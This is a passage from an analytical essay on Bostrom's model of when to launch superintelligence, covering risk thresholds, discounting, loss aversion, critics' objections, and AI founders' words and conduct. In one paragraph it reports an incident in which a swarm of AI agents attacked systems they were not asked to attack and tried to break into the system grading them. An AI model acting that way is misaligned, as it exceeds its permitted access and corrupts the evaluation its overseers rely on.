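In the simplest version of the argument, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

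(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The highest acceptable risk depends on how many years people could gain. If they would have 60 years left instead of 40, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if those years were also twice as good as life is now. The surgery comparison likewise depends on how much time the patient could gain relative to the time they have left. By this reasoning, a patient with six months left who could gain 20 years should accept a risk of up to 97.5 percent. If AI would only double people's remaining years, the comparable operation would be one that might extend a patient's life from six months to a year, and the limit would be 50 percent.

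The average of 1,400 years also depends on everyone getting the treatment. If only one person in ten got it, the average would be 176 years and the limit would be 77 percent, and the other nine would take the risk without gaining any years. A founder can be more confident than most people of getting the treatment.

### When to launch

Developers could also wait, because researchers may make the technology safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people die in that year, and four in five of them would have survived if the technology had been launched, so the delay also leads to the deaths of about 2 percent of people. These effects nearly cancel out, and in Bostrom's model the best time to launch is about eight months away.

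Rearranging his formula gives the risk at which people now alive should stop waiting:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate of safety progress, which is 0.105 when a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year. If the risk is already below p, they should launch immediately.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
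|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

In Bostrom's model, when safety work is slow, it is better to launch at a very high risk, because many of the people waiting would die before the technology became much safer. A commenter spotted a misprint in Bostrom's table, which has 14.3 years where the formula gives 31.4.

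These figures give equal weight to a year of life in the distant future and next year. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years about 33, and the highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never choice falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. Discounting can also make it better to wait much longer. With an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, though launching immediately is again best if life after the launch would be twice as good.

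One reader objected that the 1,400 years could as easily have been a million or a billion. Bostrom replied that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", and that his fuller models do not always favor an immediate launch even if people would live a billion years. Discounting explains much of this, since at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a billion years of life is worth only about 2 percent more than 1,400 years.

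The advice to move fast and then pause comes from an assumption about when safety research works best. Researchers can study only AGI's predecessors until AGI exists, but then they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety work removes risk at 70 percent a year for the first few months after AGI arrives, 25 percent a year for the following year, and more slowly after that.

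Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, the risk today is 50 percent, and safety work removes 5 percent of that risk each year until then. In the model, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk at launch to about 20 percent. If developers could have AGI immediately, the best choice would be to take it and pause for the same 1.3 years, even though the risk at launch would be about 26 percent. The earlier launch adds 6 percentage points of risk, but about 12 percent of people would otherwise die in those five years.

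Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The rates of safety progress are guesses. Without a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, there would be much less reason to save the pause for that stage.

### The fact and the framing

Bostrom's statement that "the baseline is not safe" is a fact about what happens by default, and any calculation of expected years of life has to include it. But treating death from aging as a loss from a longer, normal life is a framing, because it depends on which outcome a person counts as neither a gain nor a loss.

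The choice of baseline does not change the result of an expected-years calculation. If the baseline is immediate death, launching AGI means exchanging a certain 40 years of life for a chance at 1,400. If the baseline is 40 more years of life, launching means accepting a risk of losing those years for a chance to gain 1,360 more. The highest acceptable risk of death is 97 percent in both cases.

The framing matters under prospect theory's value function. The following calculation, which is not Bostrom's, applies the 1992 formula to his numbers without weighting the probabilities. It assumes that a successful launch would extend a founder's remaining life from 40 years to 80 and that a failed one would end it. A founder who counts from 40 years stands to gain or lose 40, but the loss weighs 2.25 times as much as the gain, so this founder accepts a risk of up to about 31 percent. A founder who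 counts from 80 years sees holding back as a certain loss of 40 years and launching as a risk of losing 80. Losing 80 years is only 1.84 times as bad as losing 40, so this founder accepts a risk of up to 54 percent.

The table gives the highest acceptable risk of immediate death for these and other cases, including a founder who counts every year of life as a gain over immediate death:

| Years left if the launch succeeds | Expected years | Zero is 40 years | Zero is the longer life | Zero is immediate death |
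|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 19% | 38% | 30% |
| 80 | 50% | 31% | 54% | 46% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 91% | 97.5% | 96% |
| 1,400, discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 27% | 49% | 40% |

The size of the prize affects the limit more than the baseline does. For a founder who counts from 40 years, raising the prize from 80 years to 1,400 raises the limit by 60 percentage points. Changing the baseline to the longer life adds 23 points when the prize is 80 years and only 7 when it is 1,400. That 7-point increase, from 91 to 97.5 percent, cuts the chance of survival the founder needs from 9 percent to 2.5 percent. This is a large proportional drop, but it affects the choice only for someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain.

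With discounting, the baseline matters again. A founder who thinks the risk is 35 percent and discounts by 3 percent a year should launch if the baseline is the longer life, but not if it is the present 40 years.

Treating the longer life as normal also gives almost the same limits on acceptable risk as counting expected years. The framing therefore mostly removes the caution that loss aversion would otherwise add, and makes a founder only slightly bolder than a careful calculation would. So it is very hard to tell from the risk a founder accepts whether they have calculated or adopted a new baseline. Either kind of founder would seem reckless to someone whose baseline is life as it is now.

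The formula is based on choices about money, and loss aversion may be weaker for years of life. With the lowest estimate from the Rotterdam students (L = 1.18), a founder whose reference point is 40 years would accept a 46 percent risk, rather than 31 percent, for a doubled lifespan.

Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. If he is right, few people use the doubled lifespan as their reference point, since someone who did would accept a 54 percent risk of death. Bostrom attributes the refusal to diminishing returns from extra years, and in the main version of his model the value of a lifespan rises with its length to the power 0.74. Without discounting, this curve implies that people would accept a risk of death of up to 40 percent for 80 years of life and up to 93 percent for 1,400 years. The curve measures value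 relative to immediate death and includes no loss aversion, so it may understate how cautious people would be about losing the years they already expect.

### Children and humanity's survival

The choice of whose survival to count can matter far more than the choice of baseline. In Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites as a forerunner, waiting is worthwhile until the yearly gain in safety falls to the background danger, which is extinction from other causes for humanity and their own death for a selfish person. Suppose the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, an invented figure, and safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk each year. Humanity should then wait until the AI risk is about 1 percent, compared with 19 percent for people who care only about their own lifespans. Binder likewise concludes that selfish actors who value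 their own survival should accept riskier gambles.

People now alive may not be selfish in this way. In *Full speed ahead!*, a critical essay on Bostrom's paper, Haggstrom objects that the paper considers people's well-being but leaves out most of their preferences, including his own concern for future generations. When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the comments, mentioning people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end.

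Bostrom's paper discusses concern for relatives. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. He replied to Kulveit that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of how to minimize extinction risk, which he had set aside. This leaves a large gap, because people alive now have that wish.

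One commenter measured how much the gap matters by rerunning the simple timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial extinction risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. The delay would cut the risk of extinction from about 19 percent to 6 percent. With those numbers, even modest concern for future generations removes most of the reason to hurry.

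Whether people have that concern is disputed. Another commenter doubted it, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. Critics answered that few politicians would be indifferent to a world in which everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. One critic also noted that the argument implied past generations should have staked humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality. In the launch-or-never model, people with 30 years left should take any gamble that offers more than about a 2 percent chance of living 1,400 years.

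### Killing 97 percent to extend the lives of 3 percent

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of catastrophe can also represent the share of humanity expected to die at the launch. A commenter pointed out that the launch-or-never model would then favor a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people if the other 3 percent each got 1,400 years, because average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would find that launch monstrous, yet a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is arguably worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

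Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97 percent risk acceptable. The figure is only the point below which a launch raises life expectancy under his assumptions, and the later models include considerations that the first one leaves out. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. Killing some people while others live for centuries would also produce very unequal lives, which some people would object to even if everyone had faced the same odds.

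The commenter answered that the objection applies to the later models too, with a smaller number in place of 97. In the simple timing model, for example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32 percent. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress may help a government deciding whether to ban AI, but it helps a founder much less, because the founder's own company would carry out the launch.

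### Longer lives without superintelligence

The argument for hurrying is weaker if ordinary medicine can extend life. If medicine alone raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 100, the highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never model would fall only from 97 percent to 93. But people would be much less likely to die while waiting, so with safety progress of 10 percent a year, they should wait until the risk fell to 8 percent instead of 19. If the risk started at 50 percent, that would take 17 years instead of 9.

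Bostrom's models include the possibility that the death rate falls without superintelligence. If AGI were available now with a 50 percent risk, and the death rate immediately fell to the level he expects superintelligence to achieve, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. It would be about 15 years if people also discounted the future by 1.5 percent a year instead of 3. The best pause would also lengthen if people confidently expected cures that had not yet arrived, because they could already look forward to more years of life.

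A commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although he admits it could greatly delay the best launch date. Others asked why he left out cryonics, which means preserving bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a slower approach to AI. But he said research on aging had moved slowly, and hardly anyone chooses cryonics even though current methods may work. He also worried that a war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order could kill many people during a long wait.

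He added that AI might speed up research on aging before it reaches full superintelligence, which he sees as a reason to pause as late as possible. Founders who expect such advances also have a reason to become more patient as those advances arrive. If they keep the same pace after effective treatments for aging appear, death from aging was probably not their main reason for hurrying.

### Who decides

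Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Kulveit made a related complaint, that the surgery comparison lets a planner make the patient's decision. Bostrom replied that analyzing the trade-offs can inform a choice no matter who should make it, and that the people who end up deciding may not have the best claim to do so.

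Consent matters partly because the best launch date differs from person to person. In the simple timing model with safety progress of 10 percent a year, someone with 8 years left to live has reason to launch once the risk falls to 54 percent, while someone with 45 years left should wait until it falls to 17 percent. Bostrom notes that poor and unhappy people also have more to gain from an early launch than comfortable, secure people.

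By this reasoning, a rich, healthy founder in middle age should want to wait longer than most people. If the founder is instead in more of a hurry, they may expect a larger benefit from AI, see less danger in it, or care about people who are closer to death. Bostrom also mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want AGI sooner.

Haggstrom suspects that Bostrom's restriction to existing people works as a "motte-and-bailey", where someone makes a bold claim, such as that AI companies should hurry, and retreats to a modest one when challenged, such as that hurrying follows from one moral view. Kulveit expected readers to use the paper this way, and Bostrom conceded that they might. Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, and had examined it because it might be part of a more plausible view. Bostrom also writes in the paper that its analysis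 does not by itself support any particular policy.

A founder who cites the paper as a reason to move fast would also have to accept the pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead taking extra precautions. But he notes that leads in AI currently last only a few months, while in many of his models the best pause is longer than a year, so a leading founder could not pause that long without being overtaken. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest computing centers were idle.

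## What AI founders have said and done

If Bostrom's assumptions hold, a founder who counts death from aging as the default could accept a large risk from AI without miscalculating. The evidence on whether any founder reasons this way comes from interviews, essays, court records and company decisions. It can show which dangers founders have considered and whether their conduct fits their words. It is much weaker evidence of a founder's reference point, because a founder who calls aging a terrible loss may be treating a longer life as normal, or may just think a cure would be very valuable.

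To test whether someone's reference point has moved, researchers need to compare several of that person's choices at stated odds. Founders sometimes give odds of a catastrophe, but they rarely say what odds they would refuse. They are also usually trying to persuade someone, such as investors, recruits, legislators or a jury.

The sums AI founders announce can be partly for show. Before OpenAI's launch in 2015, Elon Musk wrote that the $100 million Sam Altman planned to announce was too low and should be $1 billion, according to testimony in KTVU's *Live updates* from the 2026 trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI. Musk later gave $38 million. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told President Trump at a White House dinner that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A microphone then caught him apologizing for not being sure which number Trump wanted, according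 to Smith (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*.

Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than statements, but boards, investors and competitors also influence a company's decisions. A founder may also make a decision for one reason and later give a different one.

### Death, disease and aging

When Musk launched Grok 4, a model from his company xAI, in July 2025, he predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the alternative and would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

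In this remark, Musk was comparing seeing AI arrive with missing it. He did not say that he would prefer a disastrous AI to none. If he thought AI was coming whatever he did, his wish to be around for it is little evidence of how much risk he would accept. The wish does give him a personal reason to want AI soon, but he did not mention AI extending his life.

If Musk has come to accept a bad outcome, prospect theory predicts that he would be bolder than someone who still counts it as a loss. In the earlier example, a founder with 40 years left who could double them would accept at most a 31 percent risk of death if the baseline was those 40 years, and 46 percent if the baseline was immediate death. But "somewhat reconciled" could also mean that he has stopped worrying about something he thinks he can't change.

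Musk launched the model a day after Grok had attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. Hetzner writes that Musk had put speed ahead of safety because he was eager to overtake OpenAI's Altman. This gamble put xAI's reputation and the public at risk, but not obviously human survival.

In court in April 2026, Musk said that in the worst case AI kills everyone, and he agreed that xAI, as a for-profit company, creates a safety risk. A belief that the risk is negligible therefore does not explain his conduct. A better explanation is that he thinks AI is coming anyway and will probably turn out well.

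Musk has also called aging a very solvable problem. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026), he argues that the whole body ages at the same rate, since nobody has an old left arm and a young right one. He concludes that people must be programmed to die and could change the program. If he is right and ordinary medicine could change it, he has less reason to hurry towards AGI.

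Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, has come closer than Musk to describing death as a loss that AI could prevent. At a Wall Street Journal event in November 2026, he spoke of "death becoming a choice" and predicted significant progress in curing diseases within 12 to 18 months. Someone who sees death as optional might well treat a very long life as normal, but Brockman did not connect this hope with any level of risk. TechSpot explains his remarks more simply, saying that OpenAI's president will always promote what AI might do.

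Brockman's main political action near that time was to withdraw support from a political fund. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns against candidates who favor stricter AI regulation. Five weeks before his remarks about death, the New York Times reported that, after an intense backlash, he would not fulfill the promise, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Someone who believed every delay causes deaths would have had a strong reason to keep paying. But the backlash may have threatened OpenAI itself, and a founder can drop a donation without slowing any research.

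MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that Altman had invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a start-up that aims to add ten years to the healthy human lifespan. The investment suggests that he cares about aging, but here he is risking his own money and doesn't endanger anyone else's life. If Retro succeeds, there could be less need to hurry with AGI.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, has long planned to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years, according to a Chinese summary of the interview, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). He also argued that the best way to win the public over to AI is to have it cure major diseases. Cures are therefore partly an argument for accepting the technology, which he could make whatever his own reference point was.

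In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down, even though he believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

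Two months later he sounded in more of a hurry. In a video, he said that people would come to think of cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease as they now think of smallpox, and that "we're going to try to do it as fast as we can". The philosopher Émile Torres quotes and links to the video in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he wants cures as fast as safety allows, and in another video he added the condition "if we do this right". But someone who had read only the essay would probably guess a different baseline from someone who had seen only the November video.

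Torres thinks that Amodei talks about curing disease mainly as marketing, and that his real aim is to transform human beings. Torres cites a passage where Amodei hopes people will gain full control over their biology. The passage fits this reading but does not show that Amodei's wish to cure disease is insincere. If Torres is right, Amodei also sees a larger potential benefit in AI than he usually mentions. A larger benefit raises the acceptable risk more than a changed reference point does, so his true goals would matter more than whether he sees death as a loss.

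### Google DeepMind in the Musk trial

The evidence on rivals is better because some of it was private. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left in 2018, started xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of betraying its charitable mission. In May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland found that he had filed too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, so the court never decided whose account of the motives was true.

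Musk testified that OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that the insult came after Musk worried aloud that Page was not taking AI's risks seriously. On this account, a Google victory was dangerous because of how Google's leaders would use AI, so founding a rival laboratory was a reasonable precaution. But Musk had an interest in telling the jury that he had acted to protect humanity.

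Musk's emails from the time show that he thought OpenAI was far behind. AI Directory, summarizing reporting by The Verge, describes a 2016 email in which he compared DeepMind to the Super Bowl and OpenAI to the Puppy Bowl, a television show in which puppies play with toys. After he stopped funding OpenAI in 2017, he proposed attaching it to Tesla, which he called "the only path to be a counterweight to Google". In February 2018 he wrote that the only ways forward he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work.

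Later that month Musk told OpenAI's staff that he was leaving. Brockman testified that Musk saw no hope for OpenAI and said he would not work on safety at Tesla, because catching up mattered most. Brockman recalled Musk saying that there was no point in the sheep setting safety rules if the wolves ignored them. Josh Achiam, another OpenAI employee, testified that Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he feared someone else would do the wrong thing with it. When Achiam objected that racing was reckless, Musk called him a jackass.

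Both witnesses were recalling a meeting from eight years earlier, and both had reasons to favor OpenAI. Brockman was a defendant, and Achiam had a stake in the company worth more than $50 million. But the emails also indicate that Musk thought catching up with Google was urgent.

If they remembered correctly, Musk gave up safety work because he was behind, like a player who can no longer win with safe moves. This need not involve loss aversion, since in the enmity model plain calculation is enough to make a team cut its precautions. But Musk's reasoning about wolves has a gap, because another fast competitor can make the wolves less careful too.

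Personal rivalry may have added to Musk's concern. AI Directory reports that, according to Brockman, Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis, brought him up "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and once asked at dinner whether Hassabis was evil. Musk may have asked because he disliked a competitor, or because he was trying to work out how dangerous Hassabis's success would be.

OpenAI's other leaders feared DeepMind too, but they would not do everything possible to beat it. In 2017 Musk wanted control of a for-profit OpenAI, and his money and connections would have helped it compete. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, warned him that a company controlled by one person could produce the same "AGI dictatorship" they feared from competitors. Altman testified that Musk at first wanted 90 percent of the shares, and that when the others asked what would happen if he died, he suggested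 control might pass to his children.

These founders, then, wanted to avoid other outcomes besides a rival's victory. They also had less noble reasons to refuse. Brockman wrote in his journal in August 2017 that this was their only chance to "get out from Elon" and could take him to a billion dollars. OpenAI later created a for-profit arm without Musk, which Altman defended in court as the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

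### Bets of money

Zuckerberg described the fear of being late most clearly, in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". If superintelligence were possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be unprepared for what he expected to be the most important technology in history.

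This could be an ordinary calculation. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that superintelligence is three years away, and that building quickly wastes $200 billion in the other 80 percent of cases. Building quickly is then worthwhile if being late would cost Meta more than $800 billion.

That threshold depends on the baseline. If being late and wasting money both count as losses, the threshold is about $970 billion under the 1992 value function with plain probabilities. If being late counts only as a missed gain, the threshold rises to about $2.4 trillion, because loss aversion then applies only to the wasted money. Describing lateness as a loss therefore makes the spending much easier to accept, though the threshold is still slightly higher than it would be for someone who just adds up the dollars.

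Meta can also afford the mistake. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg thought an AI bubble might well collapse, and that he acknowledged Meta's survival does not depend on AI. He contrasted Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to keep raising money. Meta's finance chief later explained that the $600 billion covered all the company's planned US investment, including ordinary business operations, so it is a smaller bet than it sounds.

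Amodei has been more careful with money, even though he expects powerful AI very soon. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview, he and the host discussed whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power for a company that expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. According to an online summary with the same title, he is cautious because a company that buys computing power a year too early can go bankrupt even if it is right about where AI is heading.

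Zuckerberg and Amodei could have the same attitude to risk and still make these different choices. Meta could bear a large loss from overspending, but overspending could ruin Anthropic. March and Shapira's model also predicts this difference if Amodei was focused on his company's survival and Zuckerberg on reaching a target.

In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares on the stock market that year. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better in private. Selling shares to the public would have raised money, so the delay may have been costly, though poor market conditions or political pressure could also have made waiting attractive. The delay also leaves more of the insiders' wealth on paper. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion at the time of the trial, and the cushion model predicts that paper gains support more risk-taking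 than cashed-in gains.

Zuckerberg compared two possible losses to Meta. He did not consider how building superintelligence sooner could affect the chance of a catastrophe, perhaps because he thinks that danger is small or because he was answering a question about investment. His willingness to waste $200 billion is therefore not evidence that he would accept a given risk to human lives.

### The call to slow down

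The best evidence that founders who hope for cures can still favor caution is what Amodei said in 2026. In January he argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping AI or slowing it substantially was unrealistic, because authoritarian countries would carry on even if companies in democracies stopped. By September he was asking AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

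He gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack, including those of the software company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

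This is how someone weighing benefits against risks should behave, since Amodei's hopes for medicine were as high as before but new evidence had raised his estimate of the danger. His argument about timing also resembles Bostrom's. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the weak models of the time to learn about dangerous ones was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

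Amodei did not say how large a reduction in risk would justify the delay, but it can be roughly estimated. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people, or 1.5 percent of everyone alive, would die in two years. Even if AI could have saved all of them, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 1.5 percentage points. In Bostrom's simple model, which assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, the figure is about 5 points. A founder who counts every death from disease as a loss could therefore still want to wait.

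The plan commits Anthropic to less than the call to slow down might suggest. Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices. Limits on the pace of progress would come later, through agreements among companies in democratic countries and then, if possible, with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that companies could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage.

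His rivals responded within hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but that "the direction is correct". In the interview where he announced the delayed listing, Altman also said that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

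These endorsements are some evidence against the idea that each founder would do anything to stop the others from winning. Someone who raced only because others would build AGI anyway should welcome an agreement that all of them could verify. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed in July, states that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

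But the endorsements required little sacrifice. A company that is behind gains if the leaders slow down, so Musk could have supported the idea out of self-interest. Berkowitz points out that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules, since members of Congress were demanding action weeks before an election. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their statements would otherwise look like an attempt to shape regulation in their favor.

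Amodei also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, since otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Fear of a rival remained part of Amodei's reasoning, but the rival was now more a foreign government than another American company. He presented this as a judgment about national security, which someone with no aversion to losing could also reasonably make.

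Before the essay, Hassabis had asked for more caution. In July he called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*) and for "urgent action" in the "precious window" before AGI (TechRadar, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*). In October, however, he said that governments would almost certainly get the rules wrong if they regulated something they did not yet understand, and that bad rules would do more harm than no rules (程).

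A founder can want a slower pace and distrust legislators without contradiction. But Amodei thought that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government help. If Hassabis opposes new laws now, the slower pace he endorsed would depend more on voluntary restraint, which is hard to maintain under competitive pressure. Hassabis's statements support caution in general but don't show how much speed he would give up.

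### A longevity advocate who doesn't trust AI with his health

Bryan Johnson, a successful technology founder who does not run an AI company, treats death as avoidable more openly than any of the other founders. He leads a movement called Don't Die, takes 30 pills a day and says he has collected 4.2 billion data points about his health in five years. In 2026 doctors diagnosed him with an incurable autoimmune disease. If expecting a very long life were enough to make someone gamble on AI, he would be a likely example.

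Yet Johnson said in October 2026, "I would never trust my health to an AI", because AI systems are brilliant but still make stupid mistakes. But he wants AI to help people interpret health data, which he thinks no human can master alone. *Longevity meets AI* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that he hopes to live another 30 years, by which time AI may have cured his disease or slowed or reversed his aging.

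His caution makes sense for someone who can wait. AI might save his life later, but only if he avoids a fatal mistake now. The cancer patients who gambled on a new treatment had much less time. He is also cautious because he doubts the quality of today's AI, not because he dislikes risk in general, so better systems might change his mind.

Johnson is less definite about the risk to everyone else. He said that nobody knows enough to tell whether humanity is heading for utopia, dystopia or extinction, and that people "might be able to pull this one off". He can refuse to follow an AI's medical advice, but he can't decide how fast AI companies move. His example shows that someone can want to live forever and still be cautious about AI, but it doesn't show that he would slow AI development if he could.

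### Other explanations for each case

The table compares the cases. The second column gives the baseline that each person's words most naturally suggest, though the person may not use it.

| Person and date | Baseline the words suggest | Action near that time | Best other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2018 | Google gets AGI first | Left OpenAI to build AI at Tesla | Fear that Google would misuse AGI |
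| Musk, July 2025 | AI arrives, for better or worse | Launched Grok 4 | Belief that AI is coming anyway and will probably be good |
| Zuckerberg, September 2025 | Meta keeps its place among the leaders | Announced $600 billion of US investment | Expected value, for a company that can afford the loss |
| Altman, September 2026 | None clearly | Put off OpenAI's stock-market listing | Political pressure or market conditions |
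| Amodei, September 2026 | A life free of curable disease | Let in outside evaluators and asked for a slower pace | New evidence of danger, or fear of harsher rules |
| Hassabis, September to October 2026 | None clearly | Endorsed a slower pace but opposed regulating now | Concern about safety, with little trust in legislators |
| Johnson, October 2026 | A life with no natural end | Would not trust his health to AI | Today's AI makes mistakes |
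| Brockman, November 2026 | A life in which death is a choice | Had dropped a political donation | Publicity for OpenAI |

Amodei, Johnson and Brockman all describe disease or death as something people might escape, but they have acted very differently, so a reference point inferred from such statements is a poor predictor of conduct. Rivalry fits founders' conduct better. Musk and Zuckerberg both worried about falling behind, and both put resources into catching up. But founders who simply calculated that moving fast was to their advantage would have done the same.

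### Boldness before and after success

The record contains no clear example of these founders turning down a gamble early in their careers that they accepted later. If success had made them bolder, we would expect to find some. Hassabis adopted his plan to solve intelligence and then everything else when he started DeepMind, before the company had achieved anything. That points to selection, since he was already willing to attempt something most people would have thought hopeless.

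Musk's case is harder to interpret because he was already very rich when he co-founded OpenAI. He seems to have been as eager to race in 2018 as in 2025, although his fortune grew enormously in between. This fits a stable taste for risk better than a growing one. But his first successes came long before 2018, and they may have increased his taste for risk by then.

Amodei did the opposite of what the house-money effect predicts. Achiam says that in 2018 Amodei gave him a golden trophy shaped like a jackass for challenging Musk about safety. In May 2026 Anthropic was moving towards a stock-market listing expected to be among the largest ever, and a few months later Amodei called for more caution. His public position on risk followed his view of the danger more closely than it followed his company's success, though his critics would say it followed the politics.

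Speaking to Fortune about the personal strain of leading OpenAI, Altman said, "You get used to anything." The remark could suggest that he has also gradually become less sensitive to danger, as the chief executives who grew up near moderate disasters apparently did. But a leader can get used to stress and still take the danger as seriously as before.

Brockman's journal is the closest thing in the trial evidence to a reference point that a founder wrote down at the time. In 2017 he hoped to make a billion dollars, and by 2026 his stake was worth about 30 times as much. If he still compares his wealth with the 2017 figure, he could lose most of his stake and still feel richer than he had hoped to be. If he has got used to the larger figure, a fall to a billion dollars would feel like a disaster. Later journal entries might show which is true, but the 2017 entries became public only because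 Musk sued.
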